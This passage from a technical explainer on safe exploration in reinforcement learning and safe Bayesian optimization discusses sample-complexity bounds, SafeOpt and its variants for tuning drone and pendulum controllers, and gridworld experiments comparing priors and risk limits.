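Harm can be at most H per episode, so ζ/H is the margin as a share of the worst possible harm, and the ratio is the inverse square of that share. A margin of 10% multiplies the number of episodes by 100, and a margin of 1% by 10,000. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) found the same pattern in tasks that never end, where reward and harm are averages per step. Strict feasibility there multiplies the number of samples by 1/ζ². The paper's lower bounds show that this factor is unavoidable, although part of the proof covers only learners that sample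 every action equally often.

The comparison depends on how large a violation is allowed. A tolerance of 1 is large when the limit is 2. If the learner must come within 0.1 on both reward and harm, relaxed feasibility takes 4 million episodes, as many as the strict version with ε = 1 and a margin of 1.

Such bounds describe how the number of trials scales in the hardest tasks. They leave out constants and logarithms, so 4 million is not a forecast for any real warehouse. The limit matters less in many tasks. If the policy with the highest reward does little harm, the learner loses no reward by aiming below the limit, and it doesn't need to measure harm as precisely.

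Having several limits may slow learning further. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives upper bounds for d constraints that grow with d in the relaxed case and d³ in the strict case, so three constraints multiply them by 3 and 27. The growth with d in the relaxed case is an artefact of the method, since HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues had already obtained a bound that grows only with the logarithm of d. With the warehouse's numbers and a 5% chance of error, going from one constraint to ten raises that earlier bound by about 11%. It remains open whether the d³ growth in the strict case is necessary.

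### Safe at the end and safe throughout

Strict feasibility applies only to the policy the learner returns, so Liu, Li and Yang's learner can exceed the limit while it is learning. The returned policy is a mixture that draws one policy at random from all those the learner used. The theorem guarantees that the mixture's average harm is within the limit, but some of the policies in it may exceed it.

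A learner can stay safe throughout training by keeping its expected harm some distance below the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, analysed a method of this kind for policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. The method adds to the reward a multiple of the logarithm of the gap between the limit and the policy's expected harm. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the gap closes, so a policy near the limit scores badly. The learner also adjusts its step size so that no update crosses the limit. The method requires a starting policy that is already safe.

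The method needs of order 1/ε⁶ samples, and with high probability every policy it uses during training respects the limits on expected harm. The comparable method in the paper, which only keeps the average violation at zero, needs of order 1/ε⁴. Halving ε multiplies the first bound by 64 and the second by 16. Safety during training may not explain the whole difference, because both figures are upper bounds and the safer method also guarantees that its last policy is good, while the other guarantees this only on average.

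### Exploring before the reward is known

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) appears to contradict all this. It studies a learner that explores without seeing any reward, then receives a reward function and possibly a new safety limit, and must produce a good, safe policy without further trials. A mobile network operator, for example, may want to explore settings once and then optimise for several goals.

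Their method, SWEET, starts from a known safe baseline whose expected harm is at least κ below the limit. Like OptPess-LP, it repeats the baseline until its model is accurate enough. Then, among the policies it can certify as safe, it runs the one with the greatest uncertainty. It stops exploring when even that uncertainty is small. With high probability, expected harm stays within the limit in every episode.

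The paper scales total reward and total harm so that neither exceeds 1 per episode. Without any safety constraint, SWEET needs of order HS²A/ε² episodes, which matches the best earlier result. If only the exploration has to be safe, it needs

(HS²A/Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²),

where Δ now stands for the margin of the safest policy, the same quantity as ζ but on the new scale. With Δ, κ and ε all at 0.1, this is 200 times the unconstrained number. For a much smaller ε, the ratio approaches 100. If the new reward comes with a different safety limit, the bound can contain a further factor of up to 1/Δ² for the smallest margin involved, or another 100.

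The title's claim therefore holds only if the margins count as constants. The number of episodes grows with S, A, H and 1/ε² as it would without a constraint, and the abstract includes the qualification "up to some constant factors". Vaswani and colleagues' strict bound also grows with 1/ε² when the margin is fixed. On the scale that SWEET uses, their factor H²/ζ² becomes 1/Δ², which is also the factor by which SWEET's bound exceeds the unconstrained one when ε is small. The results agree, but the papers differ in whether the title or the abstract draws attention to the margin.

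The choice of task also makes the slowdown from caution look smaller. A learner that must be ready for any reward has to learn about the whole environment, so the number of episodes it needs grows with S². With a known reward, the number grows only with S. In a warehouse with 10 locations (S = 10), the reward-free learner therefore needs about ten times as many episodes, even before safety is considered. The data it collects to prepare for any reward also let it estimate the harm of any policy, so it has less left to learn about safety.

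SWEET learns about a policy that is too dangerous to run on its own by blending it with the baseline, so that the learner follows the dangerous policy only occasionally and the expected harm stays within the limit. The learner sees less of what the dangerous policy would do, but Huang and colleagues proved that if the uncertainty about all certified blends is small, the uncertainty about the dangerous policy is at most a fixed multiple of it. The multiple grows as the baseline's margin shrinks.

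For environments with too many states to list, the second version of SWEET relies on random actions, which it takes with probability κ/6 at up to two steps of an episode. That probability is 5% when κ is 0.3 and 1% when κ is 0.06. The bound for this version contains a factor of 1/κ² even in the term that depends on ε, so a baseline close to the limit, which makes κ small, slows learning for as long as exploration lasts.

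### Learners that know no safe action

Blending works because the limit applies to expected harm. It fails if the learner must never enter an unsafe state, since even a small chance of running a dangerous policy is then too much. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, studied this stricter requirement for a learner that knows no safe action. Each state has an unknown level of danger. The violation at each step is the amount by which that level exceeds a threshold, and safe steps do not offset violations at other steps.

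Their algorithm, SUCBVI, treats every state as safe until it has evidence to the contrary. If it instead assumed that unfamiliar states were unsafe, it could not act, because it starts with no known safe action. It also records which states each action has led to. It works backwards from the states it has identified as unsafe, marking any state in which every action might lead to one of them, and plans to avoid the marked states too.

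Over T steps in total, the violation is at most of order √(ST) + S²AH². With 10 states, the first term is about 3,200 after a million steps and 32,000 after 100 million, so the average violation per step keeps falling. The second term covers cases in which an action leads to a state it has never led to before, which can happen at most S²AH times.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Xiong and colleagues proved that if an algorithm's expected regret is at most HK/24 in every task, then its expected violation is at least of order √(ST) in some task. With 10-step episodes, this limit on regret is an average loss of about 0.4 per episode, out of a possible 10. An algorithm may escape the bound if its regret is higher in some task, but then it does not learn well in every task.

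These unavoidable violations can be small. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed gap, SUCBVI's total violation stops growing with T, apart from logarithmic factors. The tasks used to prove the lower bound must therefore contain states that exceed the threshold only slightly, by an amount that shrinks roughly with √(S/T). For 10 states and 100 million steps, that amount is about 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner keeps entering these states because it cannot distinguish them from safe ones.

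A second theorem in the paper shows that safety can slow learning even when some violations are allowed. For some set of tasks, a learner without constraints can keep its regret to about T^(1/4), while any learner whose expected violation is at most of order √T must have regret of at least order √(HST) on at least one of them. At T = 100 million steps, T^(1/4) is 100 and √T is 10,000. The constrained learner learns more slowly even though its regret is measured against only the best safe policy, which is an easier benchmark.

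*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for tasks with too many states to list. The learner describes states and actions by d features and also knows no safe action. The paper's algorithm, LSVI-AE, explores aggressively, and both its regret and its total violation grow with √K. The paper also proves a lower bound showing that this growth in K is the best possible.

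A learner that accepts violations can avoid most of the extra trials. Xiong and colleagues also designed SRF-UCRL, a reward-free method that starts with no safe policy and returns a policy whose expected violation is at most ε. Its bound on the number of episodes has one more term than the bound for a similar method that ignores safety. For the warehouse with ε = 1, that term adds about 10%. SWEET's bound contains a factor of 100 for a 10% margin, but SWEET keeps every episode within its limit on expected harm. SRF-UCRL saves those trials by entering unsafe states and learning from them, so it works only if the learner can recover from what happens there.

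## Tuning a robot's controller without crossing a safety threshold

A robot's controller usually has a few numerical settings, such as how sharply a drone tilts to correct a position error. Engineers often tune them by trial on the real machine, where a bad setting can cause a crash. The warehouse learners had to collect data separately for each move in each location. But controller settings lie on a continuous scale, so a learner that assumes performance changes smoothly with the settings can use one safe trial to judge untried settings nearby.

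### Predicting the score of an untried setting

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the best setting when each trial takes a lot of time or resources. The learner keeps a statistical model that predicts each setting's score, uses the model to choose the next trial, and updates it with the result. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 papers that applied the method to real hardware.

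The model is usually a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Before any trial, each setting's score has a normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel gives the correlation between the scores of any two settings. The correlation falls as the settings get farther apart, and the kernel's *length scale* determines how fast.

Suppose every setting starts with an expected score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a trial of one setting, without measurement noise, gives a score of 1. If a second setting has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, its expected score rises to 0.9 and its standard deviation falls to 0.44. For a setting with a correlation of 0.5, the figures are 0.5 and 0.87. The values for a distant setting with a correlation near zero barely change.

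The learner then draws a confidence band around each prediction, extending a *multiplier* times the standard deviation above and below the expected score. With a multiplier of 2, the band runs from 0.03 to 1.77 for the closer setting and from −1.23 to 2.23 for the other one. If the safety threshold is 0, the learner can certify the closer setting as safe without trying it, but it can't certify the other.

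### SafeOpt step by step

Yanan Sui and three co-authors introduced SafeOpt, the best-known safe version of the method, in 2015. The learner must never try a setting whose true score is below a threshold h. Besides the kernel, it uses a Lipschitz bound L, which is the most that the score can change per unit of distance between settings. The engineer supplies a starting safe set of one or more settings, and the learner then repeats these steps:

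1. It computes the confidence band at every setting from all trials so far.
2. It enlarges the certified set. A new setting at distance d from a certified one qualifies if the lower edge of the certified setting's band, minus L × d, is at least h.
3. It lists the certified settings that could be the best. These are the ones whose upper edge is at least as high as the highest lower edge in the certified set.
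4. It lists the certified settings that could enlarge the set. A setting belongs here if a score at its upper edge would let the learner certify at least one new setting.
5. It tries the setting with the widest band on either list.

Suppose h is 4, L is 2, and the learner has certified three settings. The band for A runs from 6 to 7, for B from 5 to 9, and for C from 4.2 to 5. Either A or B could be the best setting, but C cannot be, because A scores at least 6 and C at most 5. C could still enlarge the certified set if an uncertified setting lies 0.4 away from it, because a score of 5 at C would guarantee that setting a score of at least 4.2, which is above h. The learner tries B because its band is the widest of the three.

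The second step is pessimistic and the next two are optimistic, much as in the methods for websites and warehouses. Early on, the bands are usually widest at the edge of the certified set, so the learner uses most of its first trials to enlarge that set.

### How the smoothness assumption sets the speed

Without noise, a setting that scores 0.5 above the threshold shows that every setting within a distance of 0.5/L is safe, where L is the assumed limit on how much the score can change per unit of distance. If the margin is 0.5 everywhere, a learner that has to cross a distance of 10 needs 20 steps when L is 1 and 100 steps when L is 5. If the robot's score never changes by more than 1 per unit but the engineer can guarantee only a limit of 5, the learner needs 80 more trials than it would if the engineer knew the true limit.

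The penalty is larger with several settings to tune. To certify an area of two settings, instead of a line across it, the learner has to cover the area with circles of radius 0.5/L. The number of circles grows with the square of L, so raising L from 1 to 5 multiplies the trials by about 25.

A loose bound also slows the learner as it approaches the threshold, where the best setting often lies. Suppose the score falls by 1 for each unit the setting moves towards the threshold. With L = 1, the learner can certify every setting up to the threshold after one trial. With L = 5, each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance, so the learner needs 21 steps to cover 99% of the original distance.

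Some safe settings stay out of reach however long the learner runs. If L is valid, every setting within the certified distance is safe, so the learner can never step across an unsafe gap. It has to go around, and it can't reach a safe region that is completely surrounded by unsafe settings. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore compares its learner with the best setting it could reach safely from its starting point, which may be much worse than the best safe setting overall. By this measure, a learner can have no regret even when stuck in a poor region. An engineer may gain more by supplying a second starting point in another region than from any improvement in L.

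### Thirty flights of a drone

Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to handle several safety limits, which can apply to quantities other than the one being optimized, and tested it on a small commercial quadrotor, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. In the first experiment the learner tuned two numbers that set how strongly the drone reacts to an error in position and how strongly it damps its own speed. Each trial was a five-second flight in which the drone had to move one metre. The only safety limit was that no setting should perform significantly worse than the starting one.

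Both numbers could range from −0.6 to 0.1, including positive values that were certain to cause a crash. The learner started at −0.4 for both, which was stable but performed poorly. The researchers chose a length scale of 0.05. With their kernel, the scores of two settings have a correlation of 0.48 if they differ by 0.05 in one number and 0.14 if they differ by 0.1, so each flight gave useful information only about nearby settings.

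The first three flights tested similar settings, because the learner had to establish that the area around its starting point was safe. It then tried settings that were further apart to enlarge the set it had certified as safe, and finally refined the most promising ones. After 30 flights, the drone moved to its target quickly and smoothly, and the learner had not tried any unsafe settings. On its own, this is weak evidence of safety, because by the rule of 3, a clean record over 30 independent trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

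A second experiment, with a more sophisticated controller, ended in a serious crash. The learner was minimizing the drone's tracking error, and the safety limit was again a minimum level of performance. Aggressive settings scored well, so the learner certified them as safe, but they also amplified sensor noise. More caution about the score could not have prevented the crash, because the score did not measure that amplification.

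The researchers then limited the drone's rotation to 0.5 radians per second. With this limit, the learner stopped before reaching the dangerous settings and found a better setting by increasing the damping instead. It had little room to explore because the drone could hardly make the one-metre move while rotating at less than 0.4 radians per second, so the safety margin rarely exceeded 0.1. The researchers had again set the length scale to 0.05 to encourage caution, and they report that their assumptions were conservative for the real drone and required more flights. In general, they write, "the less knowledge we encode in the prior", the more trials the robot needs.

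### The multiplier and the norm

The practical version of the algorithm that flew the drone had no Lipschitz bound. It certified a setting whenever the lower edge of that setting's own band was above the threshold, so its safety depended entirely on the width of the band. How large must the multiplier be to guarantee that the true score never leaves the band, at any setting or after any trial? The formula that most analyses use is

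multiplier = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here R describes the size of the measurement noise, δ is the permitted chance of error, and γ is the most information the trials so far could have given about the function. B is an upper bound on the function's *norm* in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions defined by the kernel.

The norm is a single number that grows with both the height and the jaggedness of the function. Suppose the scores at two settings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 before any trial. A function that equals 1 at both settings needs a norm of at least 1.03. A function that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second needs a norm of at least 4.5, or at least 14 if the correlation is 0.99. Because a sharp change over a short distance requires a large norm, a bound on the norm rules out sudden large drops between nearby settings.

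Without noise, the multiplier is simply B. Suppose a trial scores 1 when the threshold and the prior expectation are both 0, and the kernel is the common squared exponential one. The trial then certifies settings within the following distances:

| Assumed bound on the norm | Certified distance, in length scales |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.05 |

Doubling a large bound halves the distance, just as doubling L does, but it has a greater effect on the number of trials guaranteed to be enough. Under Berkenkamp and colleagues' theorem, the number sufficient to come within ε of the best reachable setting is proportional to the number of reachable settings, γ, 1/ε² and the square of the multiplier. If B makes up most of the multiplier, doubling it roughly quadruples that number of trials.

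These guarantees are far too pessimistic for planning an experiment. For 1,000 reachable settings, a norm bound of 1, a noise level of 0.1, ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of error, the theorem requires more than a million trials. The proof accounts for the possibility that the safe set grows by only one setting at a time. The drone needed 30 flights, but Berkenkamp and colleagues had fixed the multiplier at 2 instead of calculating it, so the theorem did not guarantee the drone's safety.

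Stenger and colleagues found that most applications still set the multiplier to a constant such as 2 or 3. Many also fix the kernel's length scale in advance, usually at a small value, because a length scale fitted during the trials can be wrong when there are few data. Stenger and colleagues write that such choices often invalidate the guarantees but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. At least one team they cite reported safety violations from choosing the wrong values. They add that it isn't always clear how to choose these values when the engineer knows nothing about the function.

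### What happens when the bound is wrong

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested how much these choices matter, using 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, it drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 points and computed the band with a multiplier of 2. On average, the true function left the band at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. This count varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

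A function can leave the band without causing an unsafe trial, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt itself. They set each function's threshold slightly below its average value, so that part of the range was unsafe, and gave the learner a valid Lipschitz bound, 10% above the steepest slope they had found. They repeated the search 10,000 times for each function. The final score in the table is the margin above the threshold at the setting the learner estimated to be best, as a percentage of the largest possible margin.

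| Choice of band | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Violations for the worst function | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

With the bound of 2.5, the average violation rate was below the 1% the learner was supposed to allow. An engineer with one particular robot can't rely on this average, because the guarantee is meant to hold for every function within the bound, and the rate for one of the 100 functions was 13.4%.

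Even with the correct norm, almost a third of the runs never started, partly because of noise. If the multiplier is 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the lower edge of the band after one trial is about 1 below the estimated score. If the starting point's margin above the safety threshold is smaller than that, the learner can't certify any neighbours as safe until it has repeated the trial enough to narrow the band.

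Assuming a norm twice the true one more than doubled the share of runs that never started. The final scores fell less steeply, from 82.5% to 76.7%, but that drop probably understates the loss, because the runs began in the same safe stretch as the maximum. A learner that stayed near its starting point could already have a fairly good setting.

The multiplier of 2 achieved better final scores than the valid bands, and about 96% of its runs had no violation, which makes it attractive to someone who judges the method by its past record. But the engineer cannot tell beforehand whether their robot resembles the worst function. They also cannot find out by tuning the multiplier on the robot, because those trials would have to be safe too.

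### Relying on a rate of change instead

Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), proposed by Fiedler and colleagues, removes the norm from the safety calculation. If a trial scores y, every setting within a distance of (y − E − h)/L is certified as safe, where E is the largest possible measurement error. If L and E are valid bounds, no trial can be unsafe, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability. The Gaussian process still helps to choose which certified setting to try next. If it is wrong, the learner wastes trials but remains safe, so the engineer is free to adjust the multiplier.

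Across the 100 functions, 0.018% of LoSBO's runs failed to start, none had a violation, and the final score was 90.9%. SafeOpt with the correct norm also had no violations, but far more of its runs failed to start and its final score was lower. Both learners had the same Lipschitz bound, so the difference comes from how they handled the remaining uncertainty. SafeOpt used a band wide enough for any function with a norm of 10, while LoSBO needed only a limit on the size of the noise.

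That limit also increases the number of trials needed. If a setting is 0.5 above the threshold and E is 0.1, the reading may be 0.1 too low, and the learner subtracts another 0.1, so it may be able to certify a distance of only 0.3/L from that trial. Crossing a distance of 10 with L = 1 could then take 34 steps, instead of 20 with exact readings. If E is 0.25 and the reading is 0.25 too low, the learner can't certify any distance.

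LoSBO depends on a good value of L, and the experiments did not test how hard it is to find one, because the researchers calculated it from the true functions. Fiedler and colleagues suggest getting L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. An engineer can at least interpret L by asking how much a drone's tracking error could change if a gain rises by 0.1, whereas hardly anyone could say whether the norm is below 10. Still, Stenger and colleagues call finding a valid L "not trivial" in practice. LoSBO also lacks a proof that it eventually finds the best reachable setting, and its designers suspect that it explores badly for some unusual functions.

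SafeOpt and LoSBO also need a grid of candidate settings to list the combinations that could enlarge the certified set. With 100 values per setting, two settings give 10,000 combinations and four give 100 million, so such methods become impractical beyond about three settings. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB keeps LoSBO's safety guarantee without needing the list. It searches directly inside the certified set, which is a collection of overlapping balls around past trials.

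### Estimating the norm from the trials

If nobody can state the norm in advance, perhaps the learner can estimate it as it goes. An estimate used for safety has to err on the high side, and the norm of the Gaussian process's own prediction is usually too low, because the prediction is smooth wherever there are no data.

In *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), a neural network trained on artificial functions with known norms estimates the norm of the unknown function. To check the estimate, the learner generates thousands of random functions that agree with the trials so far and calculates their norms. It accepts an estimate that exceeds their average norm by a margin that allows for sampling error. Otherwise it generates more random functions, and if the estimate still fails, it multiplies the estimate by a safety factor.

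In an example with a true norm of 1, the estimate had to exceed 5.71 after 5 trials, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. Under the noise-free formula used for the table of distances, the learner could certify settings about three times as far from a trial that scores 1 with a bound of 1.71 as with a bound of 5.71. The restriction therefore eases as data accumulate. But the trials in this example were spread at random over the whole range, which a safe learner cannot do.

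PACSBO reduces this problem by estimating separate norms for smaller regions around the settings already tried. A single norm for the whole range must account for the steepest behaviour anywhere, which is often in the unsafe part. For example, a machine's error might be multiplied by a setting a at every step. After 100,000 steps, an error of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a is 0.9999, and grows to about 22,000 if a is 1.0001. A learner that stays among the stable settings does not need to account for this sharp increase when estimating how smooth the stable region is.

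When the true norm was 2, SafeOpt explored slowly with an assumed bound of 10 and made unsafe trials with a bound of 0.4. PACSBO explored faster than SafeOpt did with the bound of 10. It also stayed safe in the comparison with the bound of 0.4, where the researchers had deliberately restricted its random functions to be too smooth. On a real Furuta pendulum, a device that balances a rod on a rotating arm, PACSBO tuned two settings in 15 trials without a failure.

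The method replaces the assumed bound with the assumption that the random functions' average norm is at least as large as the true function's. This can fail when the true function is very jagged and the learner has little data, which is when safety is hardest to judge. The researchers' choice of how jagged the random functions could be is also a prior.

The follow-up by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, proves that the resulting learner is safe under a different assumption, that the true function's norm behaves like another draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The learner generates 1,000 random functions and ranks them by norm. It can discard nearly 80 of those with the largest norms, and the largest remaining norm will still, with 99% confidence, have at least a 90% probability of exceeding the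 true one. In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low for only two.

Not knowing the norm in advance still weakens the guarantee. With the paper's settings, the probability that every trial is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, compared with 99% for SafeOpt with a valid bound and the same δ. Guaranteeing a higher probability would require the learner to discard fewer of the large norms, which would widen its band.

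In experiments on a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt failed to find the best setting in the time allowed when it assumed a norm of 25, and made unsafe trials when it assumed a norm of 1. The new method found the best setting safely. On a real Furuta pendulum, it improved the controller over 30 trials, all of them safe. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that choosing how to generate the random functions places a prior on the function being learned. Unlike a fixed norm bound, however, this prior can be corrected by data.

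### Learning the prior from related tasks

Experience with similar robots or tasks may be a better source for the prior than random functions. Berkenkamp and colleagues tried a simple form of this. Their drone first learned to fly a circle of one-metre radius at 1 metre per second, while keeping its average error below 0.2 metres and its rotation below 0.5 radians per second. They then added flying speed to the kernel, so that data from one speed counted as partial evidence about similar speeds.

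The learner moved up in stages, always choosing the highest speed at which it could already certify at least one setting. It reached 1.8 metres per second safely, and beyond that no setting met the limit on tracking error. Aggressive settings worked well at low speed but became unsafe at high speed, so copying the best low-speed setting would have been dangerous. The researchers report that the transfer sped up learning, but they don't say how many flights it saved.

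Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues took the idea further in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022), where the learner fits the Gaussian process's prior to data from earlier tasks before it starts on a new one. Suppose an engineer without such data would choose a length scale of 0.05 to be safe, but earlier tasks show that 0.2 is right. With the same multiplier, each trial then certifies settings as safe up to four times as far away, so a learner tuning two settings needs roughly a sixteenth as many trials to cover the same area.

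The same change is dangerous if the new task is less smooth than the old ones. In one experiment in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, SafeOpt had a length scale four times too long and violated the safety threshold, even though it had the correct norm bound. A length scale five times too short hurt performance instead. LoSBO also explored less well with the wrong length scale, but it stayed safe because its limit on the rate of change did not depend on what the Gaussian process had learned.

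## The same task with weak and strong priors: a slippery bridge and a race car

In the controller experiments, one number, such as the norm bound, represented both the engineer's knowledge and the learner's caution. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the two separately. They built a small computer game called BridgeCross and tested the same learner with three priors about how its moves work and with risk limits ranging from lenient to very strict.

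### The game and the three priors

The board is a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The learner starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach a goal region beyond a narrow bridge. Reaching the goal takes at least 22 steps and earns a reward of 1. Entering an unsafe cell earns nothing and ends the episode, and an episode also ends after 400 steps. At each step the learner can stay where it is or move in one of four directions. It gets the outcome it intended 96% of the time and otherwise slips, with a 1% chance of each of the four other outcomes.

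The learner can see which cells within two steps are unsafe, but it doesn't know how often it will slip. Its prior is therefore about movement, and the experiment cannot show what happens to a learner that also has to find the hazards.

For each action in each cell, the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Each outcome has a count, and its estimated probability is that count divided by the total. After each move, the learner adds 1 to the count of the outcome it observed, so the starting counts work like observations it has already made.

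| Prior | Count for the intended outcome | Count for each other outcome | Estimated chance of the intended outcome | Estimated chance of each slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Weakly informative | 12 | 1 | 75% | 6.25% |
| Highly informative | 96 | 1 | 96% | 1% |

The researchers chose the counts in the highly informative prior to match the true probabilities exactly. The prior is also very strong, representing 100 observations for each of the 2,000 combinations of cell and action. The total of 200,000 observations equals the largest number of steps a learner could take in 500 episodes.

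### The risk rule

Before each move, the learner checks every action as follows:

1. It estimates the chance of entering an unsafe cell within two steps if it takes this action and then the safest one available.
2. It adds an allowance for uncertainty, √(VC/(1 − C)), where V is the approximate variance of its belief about the risk and C is the confidence it requires. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount, implies that the true risk is below this total with probability at least C, if the learner's beliefs are sound.
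3. It permits the action if the total is within the risk limit.

The learner then chooses among the permitted actions, favouring those with the highest expected reward. If no actions are permitted, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk.

A weak prior raises both the estimate and the allowance added to it. Under the three priors, the estimated chance of slipping into one particular neighbouring cell is 20%, 6.25% and 1%. At a required confidence of 80%, the totals are about 53%, 18% and 3%. The required confidence falls towards zero as the learner revisits a cell, so the allowance shrinks until only the estimate counts.

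### Strict limits and weak priors together

The results are averages over ten runs. A failure means entering an unsafe cell, and the remaining episodes ran out of time.

| Prior | Risk limit | Successes | Failures | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 1% | 506.0 | 417.9 | 1,500 |
| Uninformative | 33% | 404.3 | 54.2 | 500 |
| Weakly informative | 1% | 384.6 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Highly informative | 1% | 407.4 | 14.4 | 500 |
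| Highly informative | 0.33% | 421.3 | 1.1 | 500 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | None | 414.6 | 990.5 | 1,500 |

With a 1% limit, the uninformed learner crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times in 500 episodes. When the researchers tried again with 1,500 episodes, more than half of the runs still did not come close to the best policy. Under the same limit, the weakly informed learner took about 300 episodes to get there and the highly informed one about 200.

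The prior mattered much less under a lenient limit. With a limit of 33%, the uninformed learner also needed only about 200 episodes. The strictest limit did not slow the highly informed learner, which came close to the best policy within 150 episodes. In this game, learning slowed greatly only when a weak prior was combined with a strict limit.

The uninformed learner even failed more often under the strict limit (28% of its episodes) than under the lenient one (11%).

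### How the uninformed learner got stuck

Suppose the learner is two cells away from an unsafe cell, in a straight line. With the uninformative prior, it estimates that any action has a 20% chance of moving it next to the unsafe cell, and that the following action then has a 20% chance of moving it in. The two-step risk is therefore 4% whichever action it takes first. No action meets a 1% limit, and since they all look equally risky, the learner picks one at random.

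Suppose the learner chooses to stay and remains in its cell. The total count for staying rises from 5 to 6, so the estimated chance that staying leads to any particular neighbouring cell falls from 1/5 to 1/6, and the two-step risk falls to 3.3%. Staying is now the least risky action, so the learner repeats it on every later visit. Each repetition lowers the estimated risk further, while the untried actions remain at 4%. In one run the learner spent far more time in one such cell than anywhere else on the board, because it could leave only by slipping.

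This is the hot stove effect in reverse. After one harmless experience with an action, the learner keeps choosing it and never discovers that others are just as safe. Slipping probably explains many of the failures too, since a slip could put the learner in an unfamiliar cell near a hazard, where it again had to choose at random.

Mitta and colleagues say this trap is specific to their algorithm, which learns about each cell separately. A learner that assumed "right" works the same way everywhere could practise in the open part of the board. After 95 moves to the right, it would have as many observations of that action as the highly informative prior supplies. Their other explanation for the slow learning applies more widely. If the prior puts an action's risk above the limit, the learner may never try it, even if it is part of the best route. They regard this as an unavoidable drawback of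 any safety guarantee.

### Why the vaguer prior was safer

At the 1% limit, the learner with the accurate prior failed 14.4 times and the learner with the weakly informative prior failed 0.5 times. The weakly informative prior overestimates the chance of each slip about sixfold, which gave the learner a safety margin.

For a learner deciding whether to step next to an unsafe cell, the accurate prior gives a two-step risk of 96% × 1%, or 0.96%, which is just within the limit once the allowance for uncertainty has faded. The weakly informative prior gives 75% × 6.25%, or 4.7%, so the learner refuses. The recorded routes fit this calculation. The learner with the accurate prior regularly passed through a cell next to an unsafe one, while the other went one cell further to the right before turning.

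The learner with the accurate prior took the risk that its limit allowed. The limit applies to two steps at a time, so an episode with several risky steps can have a higher total risk. The learner failed 14.4 times in 500 episodes, or 2.9%. An engineer who finds that rate too high can lower the limit instead of distorting the prior. With the accurate prior and a limit of 0.33%, the learner failed 1.1 times and learned about twice as fast as the one with the weakly informative prior.

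### Did caution speed up learning?

Q-learning is a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each state. The version in the experiment was penalized for entering unsafe cells but not prevented from doing so. It hardly ever crossed the bridge in the first 500 episodes, and only about half of its runs came close to the best policy within 1,500 episodes. All the cautious learners except the uninformed one with the 1% limit came close within about 300 episodes.

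Entering an unsafe cell ends the episode, so a reckless learner rarely reaches the bridge, while a cautious one sees more of the board per episode. But the cautious learners also used their view of nearby hazards, which Q-learning did not. Q-learning's episodes were often shorter, so counting steps instead of episodes would probably narrow the gap. And a learner without a safety limit can still avoid hazards whenever that helps it learn. The comparison shows that Q-learning explored this board badly, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears that a safety limit speeds up learning.

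### Adding diagonal moves

A second version of the game allowed diagonal moves, for nine actions in all, with the same 4% chance of slipping.

| Prior | Risk limit | Successes | Failures | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 1% | 348.9 | 523.2 | 1,500 |
| Uninformative | 33% | 299.1 | 173.4 | 500 |
| Weakly informative | 1% | 17.6 | 14.5 | 500 |
| Weakly informative | 33% | 444.7 | 38.9 | 500 |
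| Highly informative | 1% | 391.7 | 15.4 | 500 |
| Highly informative | 0.33% | 430.0 | 2.2 | 500 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | None | 367.9 | 1,119.2 | 1,500 |

The learner with the weakly informative prior and a 1% limit had looked safest in the first version. In this version, about 94% of its episodes ran out of time. The learner with the accurate prior and the same limit crossed the bridge more than 20 times as often and failed only slightly more often.

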